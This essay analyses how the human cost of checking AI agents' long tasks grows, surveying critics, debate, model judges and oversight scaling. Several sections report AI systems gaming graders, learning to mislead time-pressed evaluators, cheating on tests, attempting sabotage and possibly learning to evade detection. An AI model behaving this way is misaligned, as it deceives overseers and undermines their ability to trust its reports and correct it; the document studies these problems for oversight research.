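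Research is harder to split up. Reviewers can separately check whether the experiments ran as described, whether the code computes what the paper claims, and whether the figures match the logs. In the shadow evaluations, a reviewer with one piece of the record could also have noticed that an agent dropped a promising direction because of synthetic data. But an agent that runs 20 sound analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. If it reports only that result, every analysis would still pass when checked separately, and only a reviewer who knows how many analyses the agent ran could see the problem. It is even harder to judge whether the agent should have changed course after the first week, because that depends on everything it had learned by then.

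Splitting tasks can delay the cost crossover only so far, because some of the checking can't be split. Suppose that part takes a fifth of the checking time today and grows in proportion to task length. Even if the rest of the checking took no time, the cost crossover would come only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, doublings later, which is about eight months at D = 3.6. If that part takes a twentieth of the time, the delay is about 16 months.

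## Using AI systems to help people check

AI systems can reduce the time people spend checking by pointing out faults, organising the record, or scoring most attempts themselves. A one-off saving delays the cost crossover by a fixed number of months. If the assistance keeps improving, it slows the growth in the cost of checking and could in principle prevent the crossover.

Suppose that assistance halves the checking ratio every F months:

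r(t) = r₀ × 2^(−t/F)

The bill then grows by α/D − 1/F doublings a month, and the crossover date becomes

t* = log₂(B₀/C₀) / (α/D − 1/E − 1/F)

If the budget covers the cost today, there is no crossover when

1/E + 1/F ≥ α/D

The table applies this to the worked case, with α = 1 and results in months from April 2026.

| r halves every | Fixed budget, D = 3.6 | Fixed budget, D = 7 | Budget doubles yearly, D = 3.6 | Budget doubles yearly, D = 7 |
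|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 17 | 33 | 24 | 78 |
| 24 months | 20 | 46 | 30 | 260 |
| 12 months | 24 | 78 | 42 | No crossover |
| 6 months | 42 | No crossover | 167 | No crossover |
| 3 months | No crossover | No crossover | No crossover | No crossover |

If the time available for checking is fixed, r, the ratio of checking time to task time, has to halve each time task length doubles. If a 16-hour task gets a four-hour check, a year's work would also have to be checked in four hours, a ratio of 0.002.

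The formula also assumes that assistance doesn't make reviewers less accurate. If assistance halves the time per check but reviewers notice only half as many faults in each check, they find no more faults per hour than they would without it.

### Critics

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and lists its faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic on those rankings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

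Human reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python took about 50 minutes to write a critique and caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did. When reviewers started from the critic's comments, their critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers, but not more comprehensive than the critic's own. They also included fewer invented problems than the critic did alone.

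McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic raised a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second reviewers without critiques. If this carried over to agents' trajectories, people would need a quarter as many reviews to find the same number of faults, which would delay the crossover by about seven months at D = 3.6. But the test used single answers, and part of the gain came from the critic choosing which answers got a second review.

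Critics may lower r without lowering α. Suppose a critic raises one objection for each hour of the original task, and a person needs five minutes to decide whether each objection is right. Checking then takes 80 minutes for a 16-hour task and about 13 hours for a 160-hour task. This cuts checking time to a third at both lengths, but checking time still grows in proportion to the task's length. Limiting the number of objections would lower α at the risk of missing faults, since McAleese and colleagues found that critics that make more claims catch more bugs but also invent more.

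The benefit of assistance also depends on what reviewers see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On the sentences where the assistant had the lowest confidence scores, showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

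When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better than without help. They did better when the assistant was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything made people less accurate than they were without help. A benefit that developers measure once may therefore shrink as evaluators become more skilled.

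### Tools for reading transcripts

Other tools help people find what they need to judge more quickly, but leave the judgement to them. Transect, from the UK AI Security Institute, turns an agent's record into a timeline. Software extracts events such as the launch of a sub-agent, and a language model labels each of the main agent's outputs with an activity, such as debugging or writing up. Each label links to the part of the record it describes.

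Pilditch and colleagues gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs in the 13-million-token research run a single label. Only two were labelled as forming hypotheses. Either the agent formed few hypotheses or the labelling missed some, since each output could have only one label. Automatic searches of public registries also failed to confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper on the same question. A reviewer could start by checking those 18 references.

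Pilditch and colleagues had a model label every output five times, and it gave the same answer each time for 81.7% of them. They point out that this agreement does not show that the labels are correct. A judge that is right 96% of the time and makes independent mistakes would produce about this figure (0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82), but so could one that repeats the same mistakes. They would need to compare the labels with those of human experts to find out how accurate they are. They have shown a workflow, but it is not yet known how much checking it can save people while remaining accurate.

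Sun and colleagues tested whether a better-organised record helps a model find what a person should check. Fixed rules group each user request with the agent's actions and response, and link related groups in an "evidence graph". A second model reads the graph and lists decisions the user should verify. On five research tasks, a coding agent given this kind of review disclosed problems that it had otherwise left unmentioned. In one task, an apparent improvement came from validation data that had leaked into training.

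The AgentMonBench benchmark includes 100 coding sessions with real users. The monitor sees each session up to a certain point and has to find which decision the user's later feedback was about. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of the sessions when given the plain record and in 61% when given the graph. The 61% tied for the best result among eight models.

On average, the three models found a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the share in the longest third by 11 percentage points, but the models still found no correct evidence in almost half of those sessions. The research run was about 240 times as long as the average session, which had about 54,000 tokens. If monitors keep missing more as records grow, reviewers who read only what the monitor flags will save time but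 overlook more faults.

### How debate narrows a dispute

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. It offers a way to choose the path through a tree of checks. Here is how it could work for an agent's research report:

1. One debater, Alice, claims that the main result is sound. The other, Bob, claims that it isn't.
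2. Alice splits her claim into parts, such as that the data are complete, that the code computes what the report describes, and that the comparison is fair.
3. Bob picks the part he disputes, for example the data, and Alice splits that part again.
4. After several rounds, they disagree only about whether one script deleted valid rows. The person opens the script and decides.

That one decision settles the debate. If the result is unsound, Bob can win by leading the judge to the fault. If it is sound, every point he picks should hold up.

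The theoretical results are strong. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the 2018 work showed that a judge with limited computing power can decide every problem in the class PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, though perhaps not in a feasible amount of time. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended such guarantees to debaters with limited computing power.

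Brown-Cohen and colleagues then counted how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. If the computation has m steps, the judge reads about

log₂ m + 3

bits. The logarithm is for reading which step Bob chose, and the other three bits are that step's output and its two inputs. This comes to 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion, so α is close to zero. If people could settle every dispute in 15 minutes, checking all 100,000 attempts in the worked case would cost $2.5 million, however long the tasks became.

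But a person's judgement is very different from reading a few bits. The result assumes all-powerful debaters and steps that follow exact rules, so the judge can always tell whether a step is correct. A person may have to judge something less definite, such as whether a comparison is fair, and may need hours of background to do so.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate also fails if the honest debater can't find the fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how Alice could split a problem so that exactly one of her answers is wrong and neither debater can feasibly work out which. Bob may be confident that the argument is flawed, but if it has 100 parts and he picks one at random, he will lose 99 times out of 100. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because some long arguments are correct.

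In the proposed solution, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of naming the faulty one. In a simplified example, he gives each of the 100 parts a 99% chance. If the parts are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. Alice can dispute Bob's estimates, but she can't show that one is wrong unless she knows more than he does about which part fails.

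This works only if small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, and in the example they do. If each part has a 99.9% chance of holding instead of 99%, the chance that all of them hold is 90%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for problems that split in a sufficiently stable way, and proves that no other protocol for this class can do better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. It is unclear how much of agents' work meets this condition. Small errors in the estimates would add up in a long task where every step has to be right, as they do in the example.

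### Debate with human judges

Experiments with people have used much shorter material. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that they could not read in full. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time when a single human adviser argued for one answer, which was correct in half the cases. When AI systems argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time with a single adviser, and the difference was not significant.

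Relying on a single AI adviser may become riskier as the adviser improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports earlier work in which judges became less accurate with stronger advisers because they agreed with them more often, whether or not the advisers were right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements that people made about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. A weighted vote among several judges was 65.3% accurate.

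Debate moved people towards the truth, but 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for a reward when guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time. If judges' mistakes were independent and every claim were equally hard, a majority vote would need about 115 judges to be right 95% of the time. Reading a 600-word debate takes two and a half minutes, so each verdict would take nearly five hours of human time, more than the four-hour check it was meant to replace. Specialists would probably need far fewer votes, since the judges in this experiment were not experts in the topics.

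### Model judges

The most direct way to save human time is to let a model score most of the work and have people score only the rest. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues had their model rate each of 1,918 sentences 50 times and used the share of matching verdicts as the measure of its confidence. People rated only the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
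|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| The model alone | 87.7% |
| The model, with people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with the model's evidence shown to people | 91.3% |

People handled 15% of the sentences, and the combined result was better than either people or the model achieved alone. The saving in human time was smaller than the 15% suggests, because raters got through about 25 sentences an hour on the full set but only about 15 an hour on the uncertain ones, which came with evidence to read. For the same number of ratings per sentence, human time fell about fourfold, which would add seven months at D = 3.6.

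No comparable rate of agreement between model judges and human experts appears to be available for agents' long tasks. Such a rate could also be misleading. If one trajectory in 1,000 has a serious fault, a judge that approves every trajectory agrees with a perfect evaluator 99.9% of the time. A developer needs to know what share of the faults the judge catches and how much sound work it rejects.

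A judge that is accurate at the start of a model's training may not stay accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a copy of the trained model also criticised each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. At their peaks, the model trained with the critic solved 74.7% of the problems and the model trained without it solved 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key.

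None of these scores required a person, which is encouraging for reducing the time people spend on checking. However, when the critic could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate through length alone, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. They acknowledge that this leaves less room for nuance. A fault that depends on events several days apart in an agent's work may be hard to explain in so few words.

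### When the judge is weaker than the agent

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and its opponent. They had models of different strengths play four games in these two roles. In one game, the opponent hides a backdoor in a program and the overseer has to spot it. They rated the models' general ability using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning.

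They then calculated the best result for a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every link has to succeed, so three links that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 51% chance overall.

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden killer through discussion) | 13.5% |
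| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames (preventing an AI's simulated escape) | 9.4% |

The success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate did best, but its 51.7% success rate is little better than the 50% a judge would get in that game by picking a side at random.

In the backdoor game, which is the closest to checking an agent's code, the opponents gained more from general ability than the overseers did. Stronger opponents more often wrote backdoors that worked, but they did not hide them better. Engels and colleagues used short games and models that misbehaved on instruction, so the percentages are not forecasts for people who oversee real agents.

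The gap can also grow while people are testing the judge. If it takes six months to establish that a judge is reliable, and D = 3.6, the newest agents will by then handle tasks about three times as long as those in the test.

### The human time that remains

Even if models do all the routine scoring, people have to check how accurate the scores are. If a model judge agrees with experts about 80% of the time, experts need to check about 250 trajectories to measure that rate to within five percentage points. At four hours per check, this test takes 1,000 hours, or $100,000 if experts are paid $100 an hour. For 500-hour tasks, each check takes 125 hours and the test costs about $3.1 million. The developer has to repeat the test when the judge or the agents change substantially.

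People testing an AI judge can't rely on its help, because they might repeat its mistakes and count them as agreement. Improving the judge therefore does little to lower r for this work. Suppose that, in the worked case, people check 1% of attempts without the judge's help and models score the rest without human work. With a fixed budget, the crossover comes after 41 months at D = 3.6 and after 79 months at D = 7. These times stay the same however fast the assistance improves, even in cases where the formula with F gives no crossover.

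Validation takes less work with planted faults, because whoever adds a fault to a trajectory knows where it is and doesn't have to read the rest to find it. For rare faults there may be no practical alternative, since a random sample would need about 50,000 trajectories to include 50 cases of a 1-in-1,000 fault. However, McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the ones models make naturally. Developers also can't plant kinds of faults that nobody has thought of.

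A judge may also share the agent's blind spots. If an agent makes 100 mistakes and catches 90 of them when it reviews its own work, an independent judge that also notices 90% of mistakes would catch nine of the remaining ten, but a judge with exactly the same blind spots would catch none. Developers often use the same model for both jobs. In the Transect demonstration, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 did the research and also labelled it.

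Adding more model judges may not solve this. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven models, and none of the arrangements significantly improved the group's accuracy. People helped in the fact-checking study because they made some different mistakes from the model. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people were right 71% of the time and the model 61%.

That arrangement sends people only the cases where the model's confidence is low, so they would need additional random checks to catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence or that several judges share.

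## What training teaches when long work is poorly checked

Training can continue after the crossover date. A developer who can't pay for full checks can give reviewers less time, check fewer trajectories, or leave more of the scoring to tests and AI judges, and every attempt will still get a reward. But the reward may then rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

Let g be the share of attempts that are good, a the chance that an evaluator approves a good attempt, and f the chance that they approve a bad one. If approval earns one point, the average reward is

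R = a × g + f × (1 − g)

Suppose a is 0.8, f is 0.3 and half of the attempts are good, so R is 0.55. If the agent learns to do good work 70% of the time, R rises to 0.65. If instead its work gets no better but its bad work becomes harder to spot, so that f rises to 0.5, R also rises to 0.65.

The training algorithm gets the same number in both cases. In the second case, the evaluator approves good work only 30 percentage points more often than bad work, down from 50, so telling two versions of the agent apart takes nearly three times as many judgements.

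### Evaluators with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train InstructGPT). In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At 240 words a minute, reading the passage would take over 15 minutes, so they had time to read about a fifth of it. In the second task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

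Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, because several people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python, judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work they approved |
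|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't trying less hard. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but still passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

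When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model did improve, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flaws in the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But more careful labels may not be enough, because the reward model in the first row learned from people who had judged without a time limit, and the model trained on it still became more misleading.

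The study provides less evidence about how errors grow with the length of the work. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits, so their results don't show how many evaluators would have seen through the same answers in 15 minutes. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on agents' trajectories.

Later evidence points the same way. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to write wrong solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case in a product OpenAI had released. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its automatic evaluations and trials with users looked good, although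 some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Spot checks might not reveal such a change, since developers can be misled too. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that examines a model's internal activations. It had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model.

### Optimising too far

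Reward models bring a related problem, over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it using a large reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

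They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the true reward followed

true reward = d × (m − k × d)

where m is the initial gain per unit of d and k describes how quickly optimisation starts to exploit the smaller model's errors. For reinforcement learning, the last term is k × ln d instead of k × d. The first formula peaks at d = m / (2k), with a true reward of m² / (4k). If poorer labels doubled k, the peak would be half as high and would come after half the distance.

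A developer could stop at the peak if it knew where the peak was. Finding it takes fresh evaluations by someone more reliable than the reward model, because the reward model's own score is still rising at that point. After the crossover date, the developer can't afford those evaluations for long work.

Larger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. At the worked case's checking ratio of 0.25 and $100 an hour, comparing two attempts at a 16-hour task would take eight hours, so 2,000 comparisons would cost $1.6 million. For 500-hour tasks they would cost $50 million, and that would only bring the reward model to the point where it starts to be useful. The 2,000 threshold comes from short written answers and could be higher or lower for agents.

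In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a reward model, sometimes before training had gone through the data once. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at doing what an AI grader will rate highly but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish that training against AI graders is the cause.

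### When passing the test is all that counts

Automatic tests avoid some of these problems because a program that gives the wrong output fails, however persuasively the agent describes it. Tests can catch crashes, wrong results and damage to existing features, but only if somebody wrote a test for them. Wen and colleagues' programming task defined correct work as passing the full set of tests, and the harmful reward was based on only two of them.

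Real test suites fall somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that a substantial share of reported solutions on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, reflects weak tests or leaked training data rather than genuine fixes. An agent trained on weak tests gets the full reward whenever it passes them, even if it hasn't done the task.

Longer tasks can make this more tempting. The agent from the earlier example has a time horizon of eight hours and β = 0.6. Suppose some shortcut passes the tests 30% of the time at any task length. Honest work succeeds 50% of the time on an eight-hour task but only 23% of the time on a 32-hour one. On tasks longer than about 21 hours, the shortcut gets more reward on average.

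A developer that trains only on tasks near the 50% horizon avoids this on average, but not on every task. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at a third of the tasks in one range of lengths. On tasks like those, honest work earns no reward, so any shortcut that passes gets all of it.

METR (2026) ran into the same problem as an evaluator when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On METR's standard set-up, the model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model so far. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

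| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months of progress at D = 3.6. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thinks Sol is not far beyond other leading models. It also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't purely a property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

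A trainer who accepted the test results as they were would have seen the figures in the last row and rewarded every one of those passes. METR got the figures in the first row by looking for cheating in the runs, which is a trajectory check.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

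### Checking only short work

All this would matter less if, as Cotra suggested, agents could learn long tasks from short ones that people can check. There is a simple reason to expect some carry-over. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, the agent succeeds half the time when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

That is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. So if training on short, easily checked tasks cut the error rate per step tenfold, the time horizon would become about ten times as long, even if no one had checked a long task. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can recover from some errors and get stuck on others.

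Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a related question, whether a strong model can learn from a supervisor weaker than itself. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is GPT-4 trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, it has recovered 80% of the gap. With a method that let GPT-4 trust its own confident answers, the student came close to that share on standard language tasks. When the job was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training on the weak labels recovered only about 10%.

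Two papers from 2024 tested instead whether correct labels on easy problems are enough. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase and colleagues used questions ranging from third-grade science to college level. Models trained on the easy questions often did about as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Hase and colleagues also note that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so even a developer who cares only about hard problems can do better by buying labels for easy ones.

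In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and used it to score solutions to the harder levels. A model of 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on a test set covering all levels by producing 1,024 solutions to each problem and using the reward model's scores to choose among them. This is closer to what a developer would need after the crossover date, because the reward model has to score work that people never judged.

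Results since then are mixed. In *h1*, Motwani and colleagues (2025) joined simple school mathematics problems into long chains in which each answer feeds into the next, and rewarded the model only for the final answer. Accuracy on much harder competition problems rose, and in the best case about doubled. Nobody had to check long work, because the right answer to a chain follows from the answers to its parts. But in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues (2025) ranked problems by how well thousands of models had done on them, and found that training at one level of difficulty often has limited benefit at others. Neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains over the whole range.

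Dang, Just and Jia report the most direct test with agents in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (October 2026). They trained a model with eight billion parameters to imitate the first part of a stronger model's trajectories on command-line tasks, and varied how much of each trajectory they kept. They then gave the trained model eight attempts at each benchmark task.

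| Tokens kept | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The gains stop at about 12,000 tokens. Models trained on the shortest excerpts tended to give up early, while those trained on the longest kept going unnecessarily. Dang and colleagues explain the plateau as a trade-off. Longer excerpts show the model how to recover from errors late in a task, but situations at that stage vary so much that a fixed number of examples doesn't cover them well.

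Developers should still pay attention to the later part of long work. When Dang and colleagues first trained on short excerpts and then added only the continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, successful attempts rose to 126 even at 16,000 tokens. This supports choosing long examples carefully, but it provides very little evidence about tasks that take weeks, because the experiment used no human feedback and the longest excerpt would take a person only about 50 minutes to read.

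### Skill and intention

Most of these experiments measure competence, or whether a model trained on work people can check also gets the right answer on harder work. This is separate from whether the model does what people want when they can't check. On short tasks with good checks, "do what the user wants" and "do what the evaluator will approve" lead to nearly the same behaviour, so people can't tell from the rewards which one the agent has learned. On long tasks, where the evaluator misses things, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a more competent agent would be better at pursuing either one.

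Burns and colleagues acknowledge a version of this concern. Training did little to push their strong student to imitate a small model's mistakes exactly, but future models may easily predict what a human evaluator would say. Their weakest result was on people's preferences, which are closer to intentions than questions with a known answer are.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result. Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks of this kind. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks.

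Good behaviour in short, easily judged exchanges had carried over badly to longer work that people can't easily judge. The set-up made cheating more likely than usual. One simple remedy was to present cheating as acceptable in the training prompts. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This shows that how well good behaviour carries over depends on details of the training, so a developer can't assume that it will.

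### Evaluation as a brake

If agents can't be trained well on work that nobody can judge, their time horizon for that work should grow more slowly, and the crossover would come later than a constant doubling time implies.

In the extreme case, agents get better at a kind of work only when people check all of it at full length. If pay, the number of attempts and the efficiency of checking stay the same, the horizon can then double only every

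α × E

months, where E is the doubling time of the evaluation budget. With α = 1 and a budget that doubles yearly, the horizon would double every 12 months instead of every four. Any carry-over from short or automatically tested tasks would weaken the brake, and the experiments on competence suggest that there is a fair amount.

Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so models should improve more slowly at such tasks. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a few of them. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. In another, models score philosophical arguments. The results fit the prediction. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the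 models did worse than people at scoring arguments.

The two tasks also test skills that a developer would need from an AI system to remove the constraint. The system would have to score open-ended arguments well to be a good substitute for a human evaluator, and it would have to be able to design useful evaluations to write good tests for unfamiliar work.

However, these results mainly show that models are worse at judgement, while the brake is a claim about how fast they improve. On evaluation design, METR rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It is hard to say whether that is slow, because the categories don't convert into doublings and the bar must be lower than what METR's staff would actually use. Faisal notes that there are only a few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain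 hard to establish.

Other data on growth rates are split. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which is evidence against a large slowdown. Success rates at OpenAI imply that the horizon on its research work doubles about every five months, only slightly slower than on the benchmark. The best evidence for slower growth is Naam's analysis, which by Faisal's account found that the gap between benchmark and real work at 80% success has roughly tripled since June. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months (D = 3.6), it takes nearly six months to triple, so the horizon on real work must have hardly moved. But ambiguous requests and broken tools also lower the 80% horizon, and better feedback in training would do little to fix them.

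Models can also be worse at some kinds of work even when the results are easy to check. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, though it is easy to check whether the coffee was made. Judgement tasks could likewise be hard for models because the tasks require unwritten knowledge, or experience of which research ideas worked out.

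The same note mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price doesn't predict whether a model succeeds, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR can't explain this result. For some kinds of work, a task's length may not determine its difficulty, and a time horizon would then mean little.

Task selection also explains part of the contrast. Witkin quotes METR acknowledging that automatic scoring makes its original tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar bias in newer methods, because the step-by-step scores used to train agents may rest on the same assumptions about progress as the scores used to evaluate them. Agents would then appear to improve fastest on tasks where both sets of scores have the same errors.

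Poor checking probably slows improvement slightly, because the mechanism is plausible and developers get their largest gains where software can check the work. There isn't enough evidence to estimate the size of the slowdown, or to assume a doubling time longer than four months for all work that people have to judge. The slowdown would also affect only real improvement. Approval can keep rising after the work has stopped getting better, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so a developer that relies on hurried reviewers might not notice the slowdown.
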